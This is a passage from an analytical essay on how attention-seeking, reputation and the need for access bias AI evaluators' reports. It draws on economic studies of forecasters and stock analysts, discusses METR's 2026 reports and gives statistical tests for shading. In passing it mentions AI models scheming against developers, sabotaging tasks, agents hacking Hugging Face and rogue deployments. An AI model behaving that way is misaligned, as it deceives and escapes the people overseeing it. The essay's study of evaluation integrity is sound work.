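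Zitzewitz suggests, however, that analysts may exaggerate to look talented, like the experts in the last section who know their own ability, rather than to win a contest. This works because clients learn how much an analyst's opinions differ from others' sooner than they learn whether the analyst is exaggerating. The incentive should then be strongest for analysts whose clients underrate them, who forecast especially noisy outcomes, or who expect to make few more forecasts. The data fitted all three predictions.

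Some of the exaggeration may be flattery. Analysts competing only for attention would have no preference for favorable information, but Chen and Jiang found that analysts overweighted their private information more when it was favorable to the company than when it was unfavorable, and sometimes underweighted it when it was unfavorable.

Economists' forecasts in *Business Week*, the survey Lamont used, also look exaggerated. Marinovic and colleagues estimated that the forecasters put a weight of 0.27 on their own information when the honest weight was 0.13. With the estimated precisions, the equation for C gives a weight of about 0.32, so these economists exaggerated somewhat less than pure contestants would. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

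*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) compared professional forecasters with Federal Reserve staff, who had nothing to gain from publicity because their forecasts stay secret for five years. The professional forecasters gave too little weight to information that everyone shared, especially the previous consensus, and too much to their private information. The Federal Reserve's forecasts had neither fault. This is the best evidence that professional forecasters distort their forecasts strategically, though the Federal Reserve's economists may simply be better at weighing evidence.

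Other results are less clear. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* found that individuals revised their forecasts too far even when they didn't call themselves professional forecasters and presumably had less publicity to win. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, used another method to separate analysts' influence on each other from news that reached them all, and found no support for career-driven herding or for its opposite. Overall, the evidence that forecasters exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that they herd, but it is uncertain how much of the exaggeration is a bid for attention.

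### Dramatic findings about AI

None of these studies includes comparable measurements of AI evaluators. The case that attention distorts their work rests mainly on an argument about incentives. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay Leicht wrote around the time of OpenAI's late-2024 reasoning model o1, argues that the media, company founders and social media all reward findings that a model can do something new and frightening. Evaluators therefore feel pressure to run the tests most likely to produce such findings, and those tests get most of the publicity.

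An evaluator gets much more attention by showing that something can happen than by working out how often it would happen in ordinary use. A headline that a model schemed against its developers is almost as eye-catching if the model did so in 1% of trials as in 50%.

Developers can also gain from alarming reports. A finding that a model can plan and deceive supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI, and a warning about cyberattacks advertises the model's programming skill. Leicht says developers promote such findings through the access they grant and the results they choose to feature. If so, a frightening report doesn't prove that the evaluator was willing to upset the developer.

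This exaggeration comes mostly from selection. Every number in a report might be accurate, while the choice of tests, title and opening sentence gives readers the impression of a score of 1.24, or 2. To counter this, Leicht suggests that evaluators put more results about how models tend to behave into headlines, explain what harm a capability would add in practice, and say whether a finding concerns the current model or the direction in which models are developing.

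The attention Leicht describes also comes before anyone knows the truth. In the contest, an evaluator has to be right to win, which is why it never goes beyond its raw signal. Laster and colleagues describe a looser alternative, the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the card index where journalists used to keep phone numbers. Forecasters get publicity for extreme views whether or not they prove correct, because people want to hear the best and worst cases. Journalists call a known permanent pessimist whenever a story needs one. Claims about catastrophic risk from AI may never have an observable answer, so they seem to fit the Rolodex hypothesis better than the contest.

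Evidence from 2026 is mixed. The title of a November paper by Kinniment and colleagues mentions the rapid improvement of research-relevant capabilities but not the growing difficulty of measuring them. Leicht would expect that emphasis, though the title may also be the fairest short summary of what they found. But in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR endorsed a reassuring conclusion that was never going to make headlines. Its Frontier Risk Report also presented an alarming finding about small rogue deployments alongside a reassuring one about large ones, and an evaluator interested only in attention would have played down the reassuring finding.

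### When a striking result is true

A result can also be striking because the world has changed. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which would have sounded like an alarmist's invention when Leicht was writing about o1. So when conventional opinion is out of date, a report's distance from it is poor evidence of distortion. The hack doesn't prove that any earlier warning was honest, though, since an evaluator can exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real.

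Suppose the public still expects a score of 0, while specialists who follow the field expect 1. An honest evaluator that starts from the specialists' prior and gets an equally precise signal of 2 will publish 1.5. A reader who starts from 0 expects an honest report of 1, so 1.5 looks more exaggerated to them than the contestant's 1.24.

News coverage can also exaggerate results when evaluators report honestly. If ten evaluators with independent tests report honestly on a model whose true score is 0, the highest of their reports will average about 0.77. Journalists who cover only the most alarming report will therefore mislead their readers. Someone who suspects an evaluator of sensationalism should look at all of its reports, including those that got no coverage.

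Exaggeration can also make a model look safer. A contestant with a signal of −2 publishes −1.24, when the honest report is −1. A report that a supposedly dangerous new model is nothing special makes a good headline if everybody has been saying the opposite. The direction of the exaggeration depends on which consensus the evaluator is trying to stand out from. A contestant with a signal of 2 reports too high (1.24) if its rivals and readers expect 0, and too low (2.38, when the honest report is 2.5) if they expect 3. An organisation that makes its name by debunking AI hype therefore deserves the same scrutiny as one that makes its name by warning of AI's dangers.

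### Which force will dominate

Most evaluators want both to look skilled and to be noticed. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model. If θ is the importance of looking skilled relative to winning the contest, the equation for the weight on the signal becomes

νC² + τC − τ + 2θν/(τ + ν) = 0

With both precisions equal to 1, this is C² + C − 1 + θ = 0. When θ is 0, the evaluator is a pure contestant and publishes 1.24. When θ is 0.25, the two motives cancel and it publishes the honest score of 1. When θ is 0.5, it herds and publishes about 0.73. As θ approaches 1, the score falls to 0, and beyond that point the evaluator can communicate only in vague terms.

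These thresholds depend on the scale of the score, and nobody can look up a real evaluator's θ, so how the thresholds change with the quality of the tests is more useful than their exact values. The motives cancel when θ equals τν/[2(τ + ν)], which rises as the tests become more precise. An evaluator with a θ of 0.25 exaggerates if its tests are three times as precise as the prior, and uses vague wording if they are a third as precise.

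The best way in practice to predict how an evaluator will report is to compare what it gains by being right alone with what it loses by being wrong alone. It is likely to exaggerate if the gain is larger and to herd if the loss is larger. In the earlier example of copying, the second evaluator herded because it had little to gain by being right alone and a lot to lose by being wrong alone. In a contest, an evaluator that is wrong alone is no worse off than if others were wrong too, and one that is right alone wins the whole prize.

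The evaluator's readers are a good clue to which is larger. Laster and colleagues distinguish intensive users of forecasts, who monitor performance closely, from occasional users, who are drawn to whoever did best last time. An insurer or regulator that reads every report will remember a conspicuous mistake. The press may not. Laster and colleagues note that journalists celebrate the most accurate forecaster and have good reason not to embarrass the worst. So a consultancy that depends on a few repeat clients will probably herd, and a young nonprofit that needs donors to notice it will probably exaggerate. The nonprofit should exaggerate more if it thinks people underrate it, or if it may not last long enough to publish many more reports.

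An evaluator may write for two audiences in the same week. Specialists will read its technical report, and far more people will see the post announcing it, so a reader who suspects a bid for attention should check whether the post claims more than the report.

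## Work out how an evaluator who must seem impartial or keep its access will report

Readers of a report also want to know whether the evaluator is biased. Some suspect certain evaluators of wanting every AI model to look dangerous, and others suspect them of wanting to please developers. An unbiased evaluator therefore has a reason to avoid saying what a biased one would say, even when that is true. If it also needs a developer's permission to do future evaluations, it has a reason to soften bad news.

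### How much suspicion one report creates

Suppose readers think an evaluator is 20% likely to be an alarmist, which reports danger whatever its tests show. Otherwise it is honest, and its tests always reveal the truth. Readers also think the AI model is 10% likely to be dangerous.

Suppose readers initially see a 20% chance that an evaluator is an alarmist, who always reports danger, and an 80% chance that it is honest and reports danger only when the model is dangerous. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the overall chance of a danger report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Alarmists account for 0.2 of that, so after one danger report, readers put the chance that the evaluator is an alarmist at 0.2/0.28, or 71%.

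If everyone later learns that the danger was real, the suspicion that the evaluator is an alarmist returns to 20% but falls no lower, because an alarmist and an honest evaluator would both have reported a real danger. If the truth never comes out, the suspicion stays at 71%.

Now suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the evaluator is the developer's ally and always reports that the system is safe. An honest evaluator reports this nine times in ten, so the chance of a safe report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A safe report therefore raises readers' suspicion only from 20% to 0.2/0.92, or about 22%.

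| Report | Suspicion of being an alarmist (from 20%) | Suspicion of being an ally (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 71% | 0% |
| Safe | 0% | 22% |

Readers' suspicion of an alarmist grows much faster than their suspicion of an ally because a report is evidence of bias only if an honest evaluator would have been unlikely to make it. Honest evaluators say "safe" most of the time, so an ally's reports look like theirs. If nobody learned the truth about any of the models, a suspected ally would have to make 14 safe reports in a row before readers thought it more likely than not to be biased, whereas a suspected alarmist would reach that point with its first report.

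An ally's reputation is seriously damaged only if a model it called safe turns out to be dangerous. Until then, leniency does the ally very little harm.

All this depends on readers believing that danger is rare. If they thought danger and safety were equally likely, then after either report they would put the chance that the evaluator is biased toward that finding at 33%. People who already expect the newest models to be good at hacking won't think an evaluator is biased for saying so, but they may suspect bias if it says a model is hiding its goals.

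### Why an unbiased evaluator might hide a danger

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that this kind of suspicion can stop an expert who cares only about good decisions from giving honest advice. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Saying so would make them look racist, and policymakers would then discount their advice on other subjects. A social scientist who expects to give a lot more advice may therefore recommend affirmative action anyway.

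An evaluator could reason in the same way. Suppose it will test a second AI model next year, which readers again think 10% likely to be dangerous, and it wants them to believe what it says then. How far a danger report on the second model moves them depends on what it said about the first:

- If it reported danger and nobody could check, readers think it 71% likely to be an alarmist. Its second warning raises their estimate of the danger from 10% to only 13%.
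- If it reported danger and events proved it right, the suspicion is back at 20%, and the second warning raises their estimate to 36%.
- If it said the first model was safe, readers have ruled out that it is an alarmist, and they believe the second warning completely.

An evaluator that thinks the second model matters much more than the first may therefore call the first one safe when it isn't.

Hiding dangers hurts other honest evaluators. If all honest evaluators hide half the dangers they find, a larger share of danger reports comes from alarmists. A single danger report then raises the suspicion that its author is an alarmist to 83% instead of 71%, which gives honest evaluators even more reason to keep quiet. Safe reports also become less reliable, because they leave a 5% chance of danger where they used to rule it out.

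In Morris's model, the harder unbiased experts try to set themselves apart from biased ones, the less anyone can learn from their reports. If future advice matters enough compared with the current decision, the expert's first report conveys no information. Even a biased expert then stops pushing its favorite answer, because nobody would believe it.

Morris found that a total loss of information is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. This limits the harm, but less so in AI, where an early and fairly harmless incident may be the best warning of a serious one.

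### What makes honesty easier

If tests were perfect and the truth always came out, readers could treat any wrong report as proof of bias, and an evaluator that cared about its future would tell the truth. With imperfect tests, even a correct warning can damage an evaluator's reputation. If an honest evaluator's tests are right 80% of the time, a danger report that proves correct slightly raises readers' suspicion that the evaluator is an alarmist, to 24%. This is because an alarmist would report every real danger, while an honest evaluator would miss a fifth of them. A false alarm raises the suspicion to 56%.

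An evaluator can also stay honest if it can prove afterwards what its tests showed. Morris's argument applies to "soft" information that nobody else can examine, such as an expert's overall impression. Readers don't need to trust an evaluator's motives if it publishes transcripts of an AI model sabotaging its task. They do if it can publish only its conclusion, so redacting the evidence can make an honest evaluator more timid about what it reports.

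Some evaluators may simply dislike lying. Morris's expert tells the truth only for its effect on decisions, so the expert has little reason not to lie once readers have stopped listening. An expert who values honesty for its own sake is just as averse to a lie that nobody believes, and is more likely to stay honest. Many AI evaluators presumably value honesty this way to some degree, which is a good reason not to expect the total silence that the model allows.

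If readers ignored the question of bias altogether, that would have costs too. Morris points out that worrying about reputation makes biased experts behave better, and that watching what experts say helps readers find out which ones are biased. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of true findings that unbiased experts suppress. *Good Lies* (2019), a later paper on the same problem, notes that biased advice reveals the adviser's preferences in a way that truthful advice wouldn't. But lying may also make it harder to learn how able the adviser is, so readers might learn that an evaluator is an alarmist without learning whether its tests are any good.

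### The mechanic nobody hires

Suspicion does even more harm when people can refuse to deal with the person they suspect. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models an expert whose concern to look good destroys all the value of their services. The expert is a car mechanic, and every car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine, while an honest one wants what the customer wants. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did but not whether they were needed.

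Wolitzky (2024) goes through the argument step by step in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and customers initially think there is only a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest.

1. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars and a dishonest one in every car, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest.
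2. Customers will pay for a visit as long as the chance of dishonesty is below two-thirds. Seven replacements in a row bring it to 56% and an eighth to 72%, at which point nobody comes.
3. An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row therefore gives the eighth car a tune-up, even if it needs an engine. A dishonest mechanic would never do this, so it proves the mechanic honest and saves the business.
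4. Customers see this coming. They know that after seven replacements they will get a tune-up from an honest mechanic and an engine from a dishonest one, whatever is wrong with the car, so they stay away. But now the seventh replacement is the one that ruins the mechanic, who has the same reason to avoid it. The argument repeats for the sixth, and so on back to the first customer.

The mechanic never gets any work, despite being 99% likely to be honest. With these numbers, this happens if the mechanic values the next customer more than three-quarters as much as the present one, and if customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. An honest mechanic who cared less about the future would do better.

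Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) showed in *When is Reputation Bad?* that the result does not depend on the assumption that customers never learn which repairs were necessary. It also holds if they do learn, as long as their information is imperfect. The paper traced the result mainly to two conditions. Customers are free to stay away, and any action by the expert that makes the service worth having sometimes looks like a sign of dishonesty.

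AI evaluators meet the second condition, because an evaluator that never reports danger is useless, and every report of danger looks a little like alarmism. The first condition holds for some of their readers. A lawmaker who consults one report before one vote can ignore an evaluator that has issued several warnings, and will never find out whether it deserved to be ignored. An insurer that expects to rely on evaluators for years has more reason to keep reading, because learning which ones are honest will help it later. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when everyone involved takes a long view.

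Customers also keep coming if they think it likely enough that the mechanic always makes the right repair, regardless of the effect on business. With the numbers above, a chance of more than one in three is enough. An evaluator could encourage a similar belief about itself by publishing findings that hurt its own interests, as long as readers can see the harm.

### When leniency buys access

Unlike the mechanic's customers, a developer may not want to hear the truth. It can make an evaluator's future access depend on how flattering the last report was, without anyone saying so.

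This incentive is easy to add to the running example, in which the prior is 0 and the tests are as precise as the prior. Suppose the evaluator dislikes being far from its honest report f, but each extra point of reported danger also costs it some goodwill, worth k. It chooses the report r that minimises

(r − f)² + kr

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = f − k/2. If k is 1, the evaluator publishes a score half a point below its honest one, whatever its tests found.

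| Signal | Honest | Wants to look skilled | Wants to keep access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

After a worrying signal of 2, an evaluator that wants to keep its access publishes the same score as one that wants to look skilled. After a reassuring signal, the evaluator that wants to look skilled reports that the model is more dangerous than it believes, while the one that wants to keep its access reports that the model is safer than it believes. Better tests would reduce herding, but in this simple version they would not reduce leniency, because the developer's goodwill is worth the same to the evaluator however precise the evidence is.

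In practice, access is more likely to be all or nothing. If the evaluator believes that a developer will end the relationship over any score above 0.8, it might publish 0.8 when its honest score is 1. It would not need to lower an honest score of 0.5. With an honest score of 4, it might decide that the public needs to know and the access is worth losing. The evaluator would then distort moderately bad news most, and someone who saw it speak out about an emergency could wrongly conclude that it never softened anything.

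### Stock analysts with clients to please

Investment banks have faced a similar conflict for decades. A bank earns fees for underwriting a company's initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) and also employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy those shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) quotes an internal Morgan Stanley memo describing a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

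A study of 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 found that, in the month after the rules first allowed underwriters to comment, analysts at the lead underwriter issued 50% more "buy" recommendations on the new shares than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended had typically been falling beforehand, while those recommended by other analysts had been rising. Compared with companies of similar size, the underwriters' picks had done 5.3% worse a year later, and the other analysts' picks had done 13.1% better.

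Underwriters' analysts gave worse recommendations on their clients than other people did, so knowing the company better doesn't seem to explain why they were more positive. The underwriters weren't simply bad at picking stocks, since 12 of the 14 largest did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients. The analysts could still have been sincere, even though their advice on clients was worse. A bank may win a company's business because its analyst already admires the company, and months spent selling the shares may convince the analyst that they are worth buying.

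Investors seem to have partly discounted underwriters' advice. Share prices rose by 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4% around anyone else's, though chance could explain that gap. The later losses suggest that investors didn't discount the advice nearly enough. Readers of AI evaluations would probably find it harder to correct for bias, since they don't have thousands of past recommendations and their outcomes to compare.

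*Conflict or Credibility* defends the banks' practice of providing favorable research in return for underwriting business. It argues that the research was a credible way to pass on good inside information, which companies could not easily publish themselves because of the legal risk. An AI developer could make a similar argument for an evaluator that knows its systems well and keeps finding them safe. But the stocks that underwriters recommended had poor returns, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument.

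Hong and Kubik found large career rewards for optimism. Among about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000, those who issued a large share of optimistic forecasts were 90% more likely to move up to a more prestigious firm than equally accurate colleagues, and 38% less likely to move down. Extremely accurate analysts were also 52% more likely to move up, but employers seem to have cared less about accuracy during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. If AI evaluators' staff can expect jobs at developers, a boom in AI might similarly weaken the penalty for being wrong.

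An evaluator like METR takes no money from AI companies, so analysts who want access to information are a closer comparison than analysts whose firms want investment banking fees. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts biased their earnings forecasts to please a company's managers and so get better access to private information, whether or not the analyst's firm did any investment banking. Biased forecasts were more strongly linked to analysts' accuracy and job security at companies whose earnings were hard to predict, where private information from managers is presumably most valuable. Outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model than about most listed companies' earnings, so access should be even more valuable to an AI evaluator.

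Companies can also reward analysts in small ways that leave little evidence. *It's Showtime*, a study of analysts who take part in companies' conference calls, cites evidence that companies let favorable analysts ask more of the questions. An AI developer could similarly reward a friendly evaluator by answering its emails faster.

None of these studies covered AI evaluators, and analysts' forecasts are easier to skew than a published test result. But the evidence that business ties and access make experts lenient comes from several kinds of data and is mostly consistent, unlike the evidence on herding.

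### How the need for access affected METR's work

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about what METR gave up for access to four AI companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in its public report. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Even so, METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

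Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without public notice, even after reading METR's private report on it. Readers would learn a lot from a public withdrawal, because they would ask what the company was afraid of. But since companies could leave silently, readers can't know whether a fifth one started the process and left. METR also knew throughout that it might lose a participant if it pushed too hard.

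Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it mentioned one only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some of the removed material was interesting detail that supported METR's main claims. Its loss wouldn't have changed the conclusions, but it may have made them less convincing or alarming to readers.

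METR disclosed that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. An honest evaluator would drop weak claims too, but it would also drop equally weak claims that flattered the company. If METR held only the unflattering claims to this standard, its report would be too kind overall even if every sentence in it were true. METR lists these omissions among the effects of its need for good working relationships with companies, so it evidently saw the danger.

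METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four rivals to take part. But it also meant that a company with unusually poor safeguards had less to fear from the report, and that the report gave little help to a customer choosing between the four.

METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. That deserves some weight, because METR volunteered facts that its critics could use against it and published a warning about small rogue deployments that an ally of the companies would be unlikely to write. But METR applied that warning to the whole industry, so no company had to bear it alone. Outsiders also can't check how the omitted claims would have affected the overall assessment. The account is good evidence that the need for access influenced what METR published, but only weak evidence about whether it influenced METR's conclusions.

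Access may also help METR with its supporters. In its progress report, METR calls its access to models and information "unprecedented". An evaluator that loses such access loses evidence and part of its appeal to donors, so even one that refuses money from developers can have a financial reason to keep them happy.

### A review the developer can't have enjoyed

METR was much blunter in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found the company's case on automated research inadequately supported but accepted the company's conclusion.

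An evaluator that would say anything to keep its access wouldn't have published this. A subtler one might have, because criticising a developer's reasoning while agreeing that its AI models are safe is a fairly easy way to appear independent. In the example at the start of this section, a suspected ally clears its name by reporting danger. If readers also give credit for lesser criticisms, an ally will make those instead. Readers should therefore look for criticisms that could have harmed the developer, for example by delaying a release.

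METR's review seems to have had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report it first received and one that took account of the expected changes, with an appendix on how they differed. It advised readers to rely on the first version. Publishing both makes it harder for a developer to talk an evaluator out of a criticism between drafts, because anyone can see what was removed, but it doesn't reveal anything the evaluator left out of the first version.

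The two cases are consistent. If access makes evaluators lenient, it should do so most where the evidence belongs to the developer. In the May review, METR criticized an argument that Anthropic had written and others could read. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR depended on four companies for most of what it knew.

### Suspected from both sides

By September 2026, evaluators' loyalties had become a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety and benchmarking groups were too close to the top AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about catastrophe from AI.

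Some of the ties were personal. OpenAI's agents had carried out the Hugging Face hack, and one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An employee had also just left Anthropic for METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said AI research had always been a small, close-knit field and that people who had worked at developers were well suited to testing their models.

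These replies answer only part of the criticism. The timing rules out a conflict from a board seat Christiano already held, but he might have been hoping for a seat or discussing one. Such ties are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm, so evaluators need rules about them. The criticisms Curi reports, though, are about whom the evaluators know, and none identifies a finding that those ties changed.

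Accusations like these can weaken a warning even if they are unfounded. In the earlier example, a report of danger raises readers' estimate of the danger from 10% to 36% when they think there is a 20% chance that the evaluator is an alarmist. If a critic persuades them that the chance is 40%, without addressing the evidence, the same report raises their estimate to only 22%. A developer that expects a bad report, or a rival hoping for the evaluator's job, therefore gains by attacking the evaluator's motives early. Curi describes a race to decide who will become the accepted evaluators, so some of the critics may well have had an interest in the outcome.

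Some critics suspect METR of alarmism, and others suspect it of siding with the AI companies. A report that a model is dangerous would strengthen the first suspicion and ease the second, while a report that it is safe would do the opposite. An evaluator in this position can't satisfy both groups, and the audience it needs most will probably influence how it shades its reports.

Morris considered an expert whom people suspect equally of two opposite biases. If there are only two possible reports and each is equally likely to be true, the suspicions cancel out and the expert can be honest. But they don't cancel out if danger is rare. Suppose readers think it 10% likely that the evaluator is an alarmist and 10% likely that it is an ally. A danger report raises the chance they give to either bias from 20% to 56%, while a safe report lowers it to 12%. The evaluator therefore still has a reason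 to say "safe".

Morris expects that experts given a finer scale of possible reports would cluster in the middle, where neither kind of biased expert would report. An evaluator under attack from both sides may then call most AI models moderately risky, including some it considers safe and some it considers alarming.

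## Test a record of reports for shading

A long record of reports can reveal shading that readers can't detect in a single report. An honest report reflects everything the evaluator knew, so its errors should look random. If a reader can predict the errors from something the evaluator knew when it published, the evaluator either shaded its reports or misjudged its evidence.

The two standard tests need three numbers for each report, which economists usually have: the evaluator's score, the consensus at publication, and the outcome.

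### Compare the errors with the distance from the consensus

For each report, subtract the consensus from the score to get the gap, and subtract the score from the outcome to get the error. Then fit a straight line through the points:

error = a + b × gap

For an honest evaluator, a and b are both zero. If the evaluator herds, the truth tends to lie further from the consensus than its reports do, so b is positive. If it exaggerates, the truth tends to lie closer, so b is negative.

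In the running example, the consensus is the prior of 0, and the tests are as precise as the prior. After a signal of 2, the truth averages 1. An evaluator that competes for attention publishes 1.24, so its error averages −0.24, which is −0.19 times the gap, and b is −0.19. An evaluator that wants to look skilled publishes 0.5, so its error averages 0.5, which equals the gap, and b is 1. A reader who knows b can undo the shading by multiplying the gap by 1 + b, which gives 1 in both cases.

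The other number, a, reflects leniency. If an evaluator takes half a point off every score to keep its access, b is still zero, but outcomes average half a point worse than its reports.

The consensus has to be one that the evaluator could have seen. Suppose a reader instead uses the average of all the reports that came out at the same time. With many honest evaluators, the noise in their separate tests averages out, so each report differs from the average only by its own noise. In the running example, b would then be −1, and every honest evaluator would seem to exaggerate wildly.

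### Count the overshoots

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) devised a test that requires only counting. Honest forecasts should be too high as often as they are too low, whether they are above or below the consensus.

1. Take the reports above the consensus and find the share that also exceeded the outcome.
2. Take the reports below the consensus and find the share that also fell short of the outcome.
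3. Average the two shares.

A result of one half means no shading. Less than a half means herding, and more means exaggeration.

Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that move all the outcomes in the same direction. Suppose an unexpected event raises all the outcomes, so that only 40% of the reports above the consensus exceed their outcomes. The same event makes 60% of the reports below the consensus fall short of theirs, and the average is still 50%.

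It also keeps the test from detecting leniency. The evaluator that takes half a point off every score would get 24% for its reports above the consensus and 76% for those below, which again average 50%, so a reader should also look at the two shares separately. The table shows the results each kind of evaluator in the running example would get over a very long record.

| Evaluator | Average error (a) | Slope (b) | Share of overshoots |
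|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to look skilled | 0 | 1 | 35% |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Competes for attention | 0 | −0.19 | 57% |
| Wants to keep access | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

An evaluator that says only "higher than expected" or "lower than expected" would pass both tests.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that American stock analysts exaggerate, issuing earnings forecasts that overshoot the public consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues ran the same test on German forecasts from 1994 to 2005 in *Do German security analysts herd?* (2008) and got a share of about 60%. The exaggeration grew with the number of analysts following a company, as expected if they were competing for attention. It appeared even among analysts covering the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology companies, during the dot-com bubble, when they were popularly believed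 to be all copying each other.

Some of the German results fit the theory of reputation less well. Naujoks and colleagues found no link between herding and an analyst's experience or the size of the brokerage, although analysts who covered many firms or industries leaned more towards the consensus.

### How long the record has to be

Suppose an evaluator has published 60 reports, 30 above the consensus and 30 below. Of those above, 18 exceeded the outcome, and of those below, 18 fell short of it, so the share is 0.60, about the same as for the German analysts. If the evaluator is honest, the standard error of the share is

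SE = ¼ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reports above and below the consensus. With 30 of each, this is about 0.065. The result is therefore about 1.55 standard errors above one half, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. An honest evaluator would stray at least this far from one half about one time in eight.

The same share would become significant with about 96 reports. An evaluator that publishes once a month would take eight years to produce that many, and its staff and methods would have changed by then. Even with 96 reports, if the evaluator's true share is 0.60, the observed share will fall below that about half the time, and the test will miss the exaggeration. Catching it four times in five would take nearly 200 reports.

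With ten reports, chance is an unlikely explanation only if at least nine overshoot or at least nine don't. So finding no shading in a short record is almost no evidence that there is none. Large amounts of herding and leniency are easier to detect. The herding evaluator in the table would typically reach significance after about 44 reports, and the lenient one's average error would stand out after about eight.

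A lopsided record makes the test less precise. If 50 of the 60 reports were above the consensus and ten below, the standard error would rise to about 0.087. Evaluators known for raising alarms, or for debunking them, will often have records like this.

Evaluators could accumulate checkable claims faster by putting many in each report, but claims about the same AI model tend to be right or wrong together. If an evaluator makes 12 claims about a model, each putting the risk higher than the consensus does, and the model turns out to be weaker than its tests suggested, all 12 will overstate the risk for the same reason, so they should count as little more than one claim.

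Readers could also pool reports from several evaluators to test whether the evaluators shade as a group, but the shading of herders and exaggerators in the same pool can cancel out.

These tests would require an evaluator to log a number or probability for each claim, the date and rule for checking it against the outcome, the consensus at the time, and which other reports its staff had already read. Scoring rules for predictions need much the same log. AI evaluators don't appear to publish such a log yet. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly give verdicts in words, and nobody can measure how far a word like "low" is from the consensus.

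### Forecasters who seem to herd and exaggerate at once

A statistically significant result can mislead even when there is plenty of data. In *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, Clements (2018) applied several tests to forecasts of American inflation and economic growth from the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters. About 150 forecasters had made at least ten forecasts at each horizon, up to a year ahead.

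In the test of errors against the gap, 58% to 66% of the inflation forecasters looked like exaggerators, depending on the horizon. More than 80% of them also had an overshoot share above one half. But a different test checks whether people who were above the consensus last quarter lower their forecasts this quarter, and in that test 57% to 67% of the forecasters looked like herders, so some must have appeared to do both.

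Clements explains the contradiction by supposing that forecasts contain noise, meaning differences between forecasters that don't reflect useful information. Suppose an honest forecaster's number is too high this quarter because of noise. The outcome will probably be lower, which looks like exaggeration. The forecaster's number next quarter will probably be lower too, and so closer to the consensus, which looks like herding.

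A third test, which this kind of noise doesn't affect, is whether the level of an earlier consensus helps predict how far a forecaster's next forecast will be from the consensus. Only 13% to 20% of forecasters failed it. Clements concluded that the data don't support herding, and that the exaggeration reported in many recent studies may also reflect noise.

A little noise can make an honest evaluator look like one competing for attention. Suppose an evaluator in the running example is honest on average, but its scores vary by about a third of a point because different staff weigh the same evidence differently. Its slope would be −0.19 and its share of overshoots 56%, almost the same as for the evaluator competing for attention. AI evaluators' scores are probably at least this noisy, since evaluators have to combine test results, interviews and documents into one overall judgment.

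Allayioti and Garratt found a similar pattern in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, which used monthly exchange-rate forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most of them. The test based on revisions suggested herding in 86% of cases when it used the consensus from the same survey, but in only 44% when it used an earlier consensus that forecasters had certainly seen. The test based on errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in 51% of cases, and mostly exaggeration in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt think differing views and noise explain most of the disagreement between forecasters.

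### Separating private evidence from shared evidence

Gemmi and Valchev made the test more specific. If forecasters simply overreact to news, they should overreact to all of it. If they want to stand out, they should give too much weight to evidence that only they have and too little to evidence that everyone has. The paper fits the equation

error = a + b₁ × (change in the forecaster's own forecast) + b₂ × (last consensus − forecaster's previous forecast)

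A negative b₁ means the forecaster overreacted to private evidence. A positive b₂ means the forecaster should have moved further towards the last consensus.

The data, again from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, covered 15 economic series. About 40 people take part in the survey each quarter. For forecasts three quarters ahead, b₂ was positive and highly significant for every series, ranging from 0.44 for unemployment to 0.93 for state and local government spending. The other coefficient, b₁, was negative for 13 of the 15. For economic growth, b₁ was −0.34 and b₂ was 0.57.

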